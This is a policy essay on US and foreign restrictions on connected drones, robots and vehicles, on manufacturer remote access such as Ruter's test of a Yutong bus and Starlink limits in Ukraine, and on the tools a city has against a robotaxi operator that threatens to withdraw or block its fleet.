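| Main exemptions | Permission from the Commerce Department | Drones on a military list of cleared models, or with enough domestic content, until 1 January 2028; toy drones; models with individual approval | Models with individual approval from the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department |
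| Stated threat | Theft of data and remote manipulation | Attacks, spying, and disabling by update | Spying, remote takeover and disrupted supplies |

The FCC may go further on drones. The law firm Pillsbury reports a proposal to bar companies from importing and marketing "military-grade" foreign drones that the FCC had already approved.

Neither the listing for robots nor Commerce's rule appears to cover heavy Chinese driverless trucks and buses. The listing excludes connected vehicles of any weight, as Sidley points out, and Commerce's rule covers only those under 10,001 pounds.

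### Evidence from drones and robots

Most of the evidence in the determination on drones concerns what people can do with drones after buying them, rather than control by the maker. The officials cite the damage that cheap commercial drones have done in Ukraine and Gaza, and reports that drug cartels use foreign drones for smuggling and attacks. People could use American-made drones in the same ways. For the warning about software updates, the officials rely on earlier guidance from the government's cybersecurity agency. They cite no case in which a maker disabled or redirected a customer's drones, though DJI's reported lockout in Iraq and Syria in 2017 was close to one.

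The determination on robots describes more specific incidents, summarised in The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. In early 2026, a flaw in one type of foreign household robot exposed live video, sound and floor plans from thousands of homes. In April 2025, researchers found what appeared to be a pre-installed backdoor in Chinese robot dogs, which gave full access to their cameras and controls. The officials also warn of a "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked robots that spreads by taking over others nearby.

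Researchers have found flaws that could let attackers hijack robots from Unitree, the Chinese company that leads the humanoid market. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, a hijacked robot could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over without anyone's help. A company with a hundred such robots in one warehouse might lose control of all of them after an attacker hijacked one.

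The security firm Alias Robotics reported in 2025 that a Unitree humanoid also sent data about itself to outside servers every few minutes without notifying its owner. Unitree says that data from its robots stays in the United States. Alias has a commercial interest in the subject, and its *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* announces that news and then promotes the firm's own security tools.

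The flaws in Unitree's robots are serious, but they are better evidence of poor security than of Chinese state control. Criminals could exploit them as easily as Chinese intelligence officers could, and robots from other countries may have similar weaknesses. A deliberate backdoor would be much stronger evidence of state control, because it would mean the maker had secretly kept access to the robots it sold.

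### A Chinese bus in a Norwegian mine

Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding area, ran the clearest public test of a manufacturer's access to vehicles it has sold. In 2025 it took two electric buses into a mine, where the rock blocked outside signals, and had specialists examine how the buses communicated. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL.

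According to press reports, Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update its software and diagnose faults. This access included the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Yutong could not drive the bus remotely, and the bus's cameras had no internet connection. Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had misused its access.

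Yutong replied that it follows the law wherever its buses run and uses their data only for maintenance and improvement. Ruter's finding was about what Yutong could do, so this reply doesn't contradict it.

The test is strong evidence that a maker can disable a vehicle it has sold, because the specialists examined access that the maker uses for normal maintenance. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese buses are unusual. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, but it was also older. A new European or American bus with remote updates might give its maker just as much control. Ruter would have to test buses of the same age from several countries to find out.

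### Sending patches through the feared channel

Unitree announced in September 2025 that it had corrected most of the flaws and would send updates to its customers. An owner who distrusts Unitree must either refuse the update and leave the robot open to hijackers, or accept it and run new software from the company that might be the threat.

For about a month, FCC rules prevented makers of foreign drones from sending even security patches. In October 2025, the FCC adopted a rule that barred changes to equipment on its Covered List, including models it had already approved. The rule took effect in December, and it covered foreign drones once the FCC added them to the list later that month.

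On 21 January 2026, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted this restriction for already approved drones until January 2027. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) then extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029 and allowed a wider range of updates. The engineering office plans to recommend that the commission consider making the waiver part of its rules. The FCC issued a similar waiver for robots on the same day as the listing, so their owners were never without one.

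The waivers allow software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including those that fix security flaws or keep a device compatible with new operating systems. But they don't require a new inspection of the code. Makers generally don't have to file minor changes with the FCC, and whether a change is minor depends on the characteristics the maker reported for approval, mainly those of the device's radio. A maker might therefore be able to change how a drone flies without filing anything, as long as its radio signals stay the same.

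For machines Americans already own, the waivers leave open the channel that the determination warns about. This is probably the right choice for now, because known flaws are a more immediate danger than a hypothetical order from Beijing. But it means the ban can reduce the threat only gradually, as people replace their old machines.

For cars, Commerce instead lets software components that suppliers finished before 17 March 2026 stay in new vehicles, but only if no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them after that date. A carmaker can keep using old Chinese code if it finds another company to maintain it. This protects better against a hostile update, but the new programmers may not understand the code as well as the original ones. The rule also exempts firmware, so the low-level software inside a Chinese modem can remain legal until the hardware ban begins.

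Ruter plans to require stronger security in future purchases and to delay incoming updates so that it can inspect them before they reach the buses. Inspectors might miss a hidden instruction, but even a short delay would prevent the maker from stopping every bus at once. This protection works whatever country the maker comes from.

### Military bases in other countries

Several other governments have mainly tried to keep Chinese cars away from sensitive places. According to press reports, Israel's army began withdrawing Chinese-made cars from its officers in late 2025, and Britain's Ministry of Defence has restricted where cars with Chinese parts can park near some military sites. In early 2026, Poland barred Chinese cars from military facilities.

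The US Senate is considering a similar restriction. A provision in its defense bill would keep vehicles already subject to the Commerce Department's ban off military property after 1 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*. From 2029, it would also keep out other vehicles that the Department of War links to foreign entities of concern.

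These measures make it harder to film a base or record conversations there, but they would not stop a maker from disabling cars in a city. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed broader powers that would let the EU restrict suppliers it considers risky in 18 sectors, including connected vehicles and drones.

Beijing has similar worries about foreign cars. In 2021 the Chinese military reportedly barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. China will also require new cars with driver assistance to support remote management, data recording and continuous safety monitoring, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). The standard has a safety purpose, but it also ensures that these cars have the kind of connection that worries other governments.

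### The charge of protectionism

DJI responded to the December listing by calling concerns about its data security baseless and protectionist, according to press reports. It had asked US agencies to carry out the security review that a 2024 law called for, but no agency published one. *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the listing faced its first challenges, including one from DJI.

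The Chinese government had made the same complaint about cars. TRT World's *US prepares to ban Chinese tech in self-driving cars* quotes the foreign ministry urging the United States to respect "principles of fair competition". The ministry argued that Chinese cars were popular because their makers had survived fierce competition and developed better technology.

The charge is most convincing against the listings of drones and robots. A stated aim of the determination on drones is to build up American manufacturing, and the listings also apply to machines from allied countries. To get approval for a foreign robot, a company has to explain how many workers it will hire in the United States, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest. It also has to say where the software comes from and who is responsible for updates, but nobody has to test the robot for hidden access. The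 questions about software and updates contradict a report, cited by The Decoder, that the application contains no security questions.

*Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the robot ban but describes its result as "a protected commercial market". The FCC (2026) notes that the listing does not affect federal purchases. This is odd if the robots endanger national security, although separate purchasing rules may restrict some of those purchases.

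The test for robots fits the stated threat badly, because the place of assembly does not determine who holds the signing key for a robot's software updates. An American company that builds its robots in Japan and writes all their software in California needs an exemption, but a Chinese company could in principle build robots in Ohio with enough American parts and update them from Hangzhou without falling under the listing for robots.

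Officials may apply the rules more narrowly than they wrote them. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that approvals for other products have gone mostly to companies from the United States and allied countries. Morrison Foerster expects applicants that rely heavily on Chinese suppliers to fail. The first approvals for robots went to products from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals* (2026).

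The connected vehicle rule is easier to defend on security grounds because it focuses on software, connectivity and the governments that could give orders to the companies supplying them. It also protects American carmakers from Chinese competition, but it can do that and still address a real danger. Ruter's test shows that a manufacturer can have remote access to its vehicles, and Chinese law might require a company to misuse that access.

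### What the rules leave to American companies

None of the three measures limits what an American company can do with a fleet it controls. Waymo, for example, uses vans from the Chinese brand Zeekr. Officials wrote the connected vehicle rule to prevent a company like Zeekr from remotely taking control of cars from China, but the rule does not restrict the orders Waymo gives its vans in San Francisco.

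The United States has a good reason to treat the two companies differently. American police and courts can reach Waymo's executives, and no foreign government can easily order Waymo to attack its own customers. A foreign maker's managers may be beyond the reach of American courts and may have no choice but to obey their own government. These differences affect who might give a hostile order and whom the state could punish for it, but the cars would respond in the same way to either company.

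Keeping out new foreign drones and robots could give domestic operators more power, because customers would have fewer alternatives if an operator threatened to withdraw its service. The effect should be small while approved foreign models remain on sale, but could grow as those models become outdated.

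## When companies use a network against a government, and what the government can do back

The rules on foreign makers would not help a city threatened by an American robotaxi company. No such company appears to have made such a threat, but two other cases are useful comparisons. Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, in 2016 after losing a vote on background checks for drivers, and the city managed without them. Ukraine's army has repeatedly lost its SpaceX satellite service, and has had far more trouble because it has no good substitute.

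### Austin without Uber and Lyft

In December 2015 Austin's city council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint background checks. Uber and Lyft said their own checks were good enough. A political committee they backed collected signatures for a public vote on repealing the rule, and both companies vowed to leave if they lost, according to KUT News' *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). *Uber, Lyft set to leave Texas city over fingerprinting rule* (2016) reports that they put $8.6 million into the campaign, the most expensive in the city's history. On 7 May 2016 voters kept the rule by 56% to 44%, with turnout of about 17%. The companies stopped their services the following Monday (Reuters' *Uber and Lyft Have Shuttered Their Services in Austin* (2016)).

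The threat was believable because Lyft had already left Houston over a similar rule, and Mekelburg (2016) reports that Uber had threatened that April to follow. The companies could have stayed longer, since drivers had until 1 February 2017 to pass the checks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin. Why do they oppose fingerprinting?*, though the city was phasing the checks in before then. Uber and Lyft were probably also thinking of other cities, since Los Angeles Times' *Uber and Lyft halt service in Austin, Texas* (2016) mentions similar disputes in Chicago, Los Angeles and Atlanta.

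Drivers suffered most at first. The Institute for Justice, which opposed the rule, reported in *Over 10,000 Uber and Lyft Drivers Not Working* (2016) that about 10,000 were out of work. Smaller apps, including a new non-profit called RideAustin, moved in and signed up many of the same drivers. Robert Hampshire of the University of Michigan and his colleagues later surveyed former Uber and Lyft riders and found that roughly four in ten had switched to another app and about as many to their own cars.

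The council did not give in, but the state gave the companies what they wanted a year later. On 29 May 2017 Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100, which replaced city rules on ride-hailing with a state licence that did not require fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day.

The withdrawal probably helped the bill by giving legislators a well-known example of a city without the two main apps, but it was probably not the main cause. Legislators had considered a statewide bill in 2015, before the companies left, and most other states passed similar laws without any large city losing its service. The companies also lobbied heavily, and Texas's Republican leaders were overruling cities on many other subjects at the time. Uber and Lyft might well have won the same law without leaving.

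### Ukraine's satellite link

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has more than 11,000 satellites. Ukraine's army has used it since 2022 to talk to its units and fly drones. SpaceX first supplied it through donations and a contract with the US foreign aid agency, and in June 2023 the Pentagon announced it was buying the service for Ukraine, according to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023).

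People often confuse two incidents from September 2022, one of which concerns Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction. It is therefore fairly well established that Musk refused to provide coverage for a Ukrainian attack, but not that he cut off a service Ukraine was already using.

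The other incident is more serious and less certain. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake in 2022. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) says the report relied on three people familiar with the command. According to RBC-Ukraine, employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) says surveillance drones lost contact and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to the Ukrainian site dev.ua. If the report is right, the shutdown delayed Ukraine but did not stop it from retaking the city of Kherson, which Russian troops left in November 2022.

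In February 2026 SpaceX used the same kind of control in Ukraine's favour. Russian forces had been mounting smuggled terminals on attack drones, and at Kyiv's request SpaceX blocked every terminal in Ukraine that was not on an approved list. One Ukrainian adviser called this a "catastrophe" for the Russians. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a pro-Kremlin blogger who admitted that there were "no alternatives at all, right now", though another said that the radios still worked. The block also cut off some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered.

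### Who slowed down Starshield?

In mid-October 2026 Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite connection when they flew faster than about 160 km/h. The limit mainly affected Starshield, the military version of Starlink, and the army received no warning, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Interceptor drones must fly faster than the limit allows to catch the jet-powered drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities.

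Nobody has admitted ordering the limit. Reuters' sources said that the order came from inside the White House, as The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* reports, while the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given it himself. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so only the military or the president could decide. President Donald Trump said, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*

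Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that connections were working again at over 400 km/h (The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026)). On 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said the speed limit was back along the whole front, and that some Russian drones had hit their targets because interceptors were too slow. SpaceX answered, "This is false. There has been no change" (The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026)). Главред's *Обмеження Starshield зняли лише частково* reports that SpaceX later blamed a technical problem. By late November service was normal in the territory Ukraine controls, but limits remained over occupied areas. Zelensky compared his search for an explanation to "ping-pong", in which each side blames the other (Fakti.bg's *Zelenskyy announces Starlink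 update*).

The October limit may have been coercion. Days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the United States threatened to stop sharing intelligence and block arms deliveries unless Ukraine stopped bombing Russian oil refineries. The drones that hit the refineries do not use Starlink, so slowing it down could not have stopped the attacks directly. It could only have hurt Ukraine until it chose to stop them. But no one has shown that the limit was connected to the threat. If the limit was meant to end the strikes, it failed, because Ukraine suspended them for a time but resumed them by the end of October, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

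A satellite network gives its controller a much stronger position than a robotaxi fleet does, mainly because substitutes are scarce. Austin had new apps within weeks. Fakti.bg reports that Ukraine has considered the European network OneWeb, but not as a full or immediate replacement. Ukraine also can't impound satellites as it could cars. The controller can limit service by place, speed or terminal and keep its revenue from other customers, whereas a robotaxi company that leaves a city loses all its fares there. A dropped connection is also easier to pass off as a technical fault than the withdrawal of a thousand cars.

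Ukraine has no authority over SpaceX, so it depends on American politicians. The Insider reports that 105 members of Congress demanded an explanation and full service, and that the Pentagon had declined to investigate the October limit. An American city is better placed because its state can punish the company.

### Permits, seizures and arrests

**Suspending permits.** On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped on top of her. The California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to KQED, Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision.

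Cruise kept only its permit to test cars with a safety driver. It soon stopped driverless service across the country, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. The suspension shows how much a company can lose, but it worked because Cruise obeyed, as the department has no switch that stops the cars.

**Seizure and compelled production.** Police don't need a judge's approval to tow a car that blocks a street, but taking over a whole company is much harder. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal less than two months later. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require a company to fill government orders before its other work. President Donald Trump used it in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators, and the first ones reached hospitals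 about three weeks later. It is unclear whether the act could force a robotaxi company to keep carrying passengers.

**Cutting power or mobile service.** In August 2020 Los Angeles cut off electricity to a house in the Hollywood Hills after its tenants kept holding parties during the pandemic. A city with its own electricity company could do the same to a charging depot, but cars already charged would keep running for hours. In August 2011 BART, San Francisco's regional railway, switched off mobile service in several of its stations for about three hours to hinder a protest. Cutting off a fleet's mobile service could backfire, because some robotaxis stop where they are when they lose contact.

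**Bringing down drones.** Until recently, only a few federal agencies could lawfully jam or shoot down a drone in the United States. The FBI has used this power at events such as the Super Bowl. In December 2025, Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of its annual defence bill. The Act lets state and local police who have completed federal training use the same power against drones that pose a credible threat. A trained crew can act within minutes if it is already in place with its equipment, but most police forces won't have one on duty on an ordinary weekday.

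**Arresting executives.** French police detained two Uber managers on 29 June 2015 over UberPop, a service that used unlicensed drivers, and Uber suspended it four days later. Taxi drivers had also been rioting against UberPop, so the arrests may not have been decisive. Arrest is probably the best way to stop a chief executive from giving a second order, as long as the executive is in the country and nobody else is willing to give it.

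The table shows how well each tool would work in the two hardest situations: when a company acts within minutes, and when the government needs the fleet itself.

| Tool | If the company acts within minutes | If the government depends on the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending permits | Too late, and the company has to obey | Takes away the service the government needs |
| Seizure or compelled production | Towing can start at once but takes hours; a takeover takes days or weeks | The best option, but only if someone can run the software |
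| Cutting power or mobile service | Little use, since a parked car needs neither | Also stops the service |
| Bringing down drones | Can work if a crew is in place | Protects against an attack but cannot restore deliveries |
| Arresting executives | Too late for the first order | Can work if the staff will restart the service |

The government's slow tools still matter to a company that wants to stay in business, because it has to think about the following month. They would have much less effect on an executive who expected to lose the company anyway.

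### An operator threatens to halt its cars

Suppose a company has 1,200 robotaxis in San Francisco, as Waymo did in September 2026, and the city introduces a $1 fee per trip. The company threatens to withdraw every car until the city drops the fee.

If each car makes 20 trips a day at $20 each, the fleet earns $480,000 a day and the fee takes $24,000, or 5%. These are round numbers for illustration. Withdrawing for a month would cost the company $14.4 million in lost fares, equal to 600 days of the fee. In general, a withdrawal of *T* days costs as much as *T*/*f* days of a fee that takes a share *f* of revenue. The company would save on charging and cleaning, but it might also lose customers permanently.

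The threat is therefore not very credible if only this fee is at stake. It becomes more credible if the company fears that twenty other cities will copy the fee, which may be how Uber and Lyft saw Austin. Even if the company withdrew, the city would lose 24,000 rides a day but still have buses, taxis, Uber and rival robotaxis. Most likely, the council would keep its fee, rivals would take over many of the riders, and the company would ask the state to overrule the city, which it could have done without withdrawing any cars.

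The company might instead threaten to stop its cars in traffic. Stopping them would hurt the city far more, because they could block its main junctions and delay ambulances. But it would also be a crime, and the company's name on every car would show who was responsible. The company could expect to lose its state permits at once, and probably its business in other states, and its executives could go to prison for extortion.

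A council that believed the threat might postpone its vote for a few days, since people could die. The delay would give the police time to find tow trucks and the state time to prepare a suspension. If the company went ahead, the city would probably suffer badly for a day, and the company would probably not survive. A rational company would not do it over a fee, but an executive who was angry, desperate or convinced that the city would give in might.

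### An operator orders its machines to seize a building

Suppose the same company wants the city to cancel an investigation into its safety record. The chief executive orders the fleet to seize city hall and offers to return the building once the investigation ends.

With today's machines, the company could surround the building but not take it. If the block measures 400 metres around, 80 cars parked end to end would enclose it. They could arrive within an hour or so through ordinary dispatch and keep other vehicles out, but people could climb between them. Delivery drones flown outside the windows would frighten people but not stop them from leaving. The company has no machines that could take over the inside, because humanoids are still too few and too clumsy.

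The San Francisco police could end the siege without the company's help. At 20 minutes per car, five tow crews could remove all 80 empty cars in about five and a half hours, and they would only need to move a few to open a way through.

The company would lose its permits and its cars, and its chief executive would probably be in custody by evening. City officials would have no reason to cancel the investigation, since they could get the building back faster by waiting than by giving in. The threat would be worth making only if the machines could hurt the people inside, and the company would have to arm the machines first.

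### One fleet that everyone needs

A much larger fleet would change the first scenario more than the second. The company's trade-off would stay the same, because its lost fares and the fee both grow with the number of trips, but the city's losses would grow faster. Once most people had given up their cars and the city had cut its buses, a withdrawal would keep nurses from hospitals and children from school. A big enough fleet could also split the road network into disconnected parts, even if its cars stopped at random.

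If the same company were the only supplier, suspending its permits would cause the very disruption it could threaten. The state would have to choose, as Ukraine does with SpaceX, between tolerating the company's behaviour and losing a service it cannot replace. The problem would be worse if ambulances or police drones ran on the same software, since the government would then need the company's help to act against it.

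Seizing the fleet would help only if the government could run it. When British rail companies have failed, the government has taken over their services with the same trains and staff, and most passengers have noticed little. A robotaxi fleet would be harder to take over, because the cars depend on servers, maps and signing keys that the company controls. A city could prepare by requiring the company to deposit working copies of these with a trustee and by practising a handover every year, though few companies would agree to that willingly.

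Forethought recommends that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent providers, and the same advice applies to robot fleets. If three companies each carry a third of a city's passengers, one of them can still cause serious trouble by leaving, but the other two can add trips and have a strong incentive to do so. The city would have to license the second and third companies before it needed them, and make sure the three didn't all rent their driving software from the same maker.
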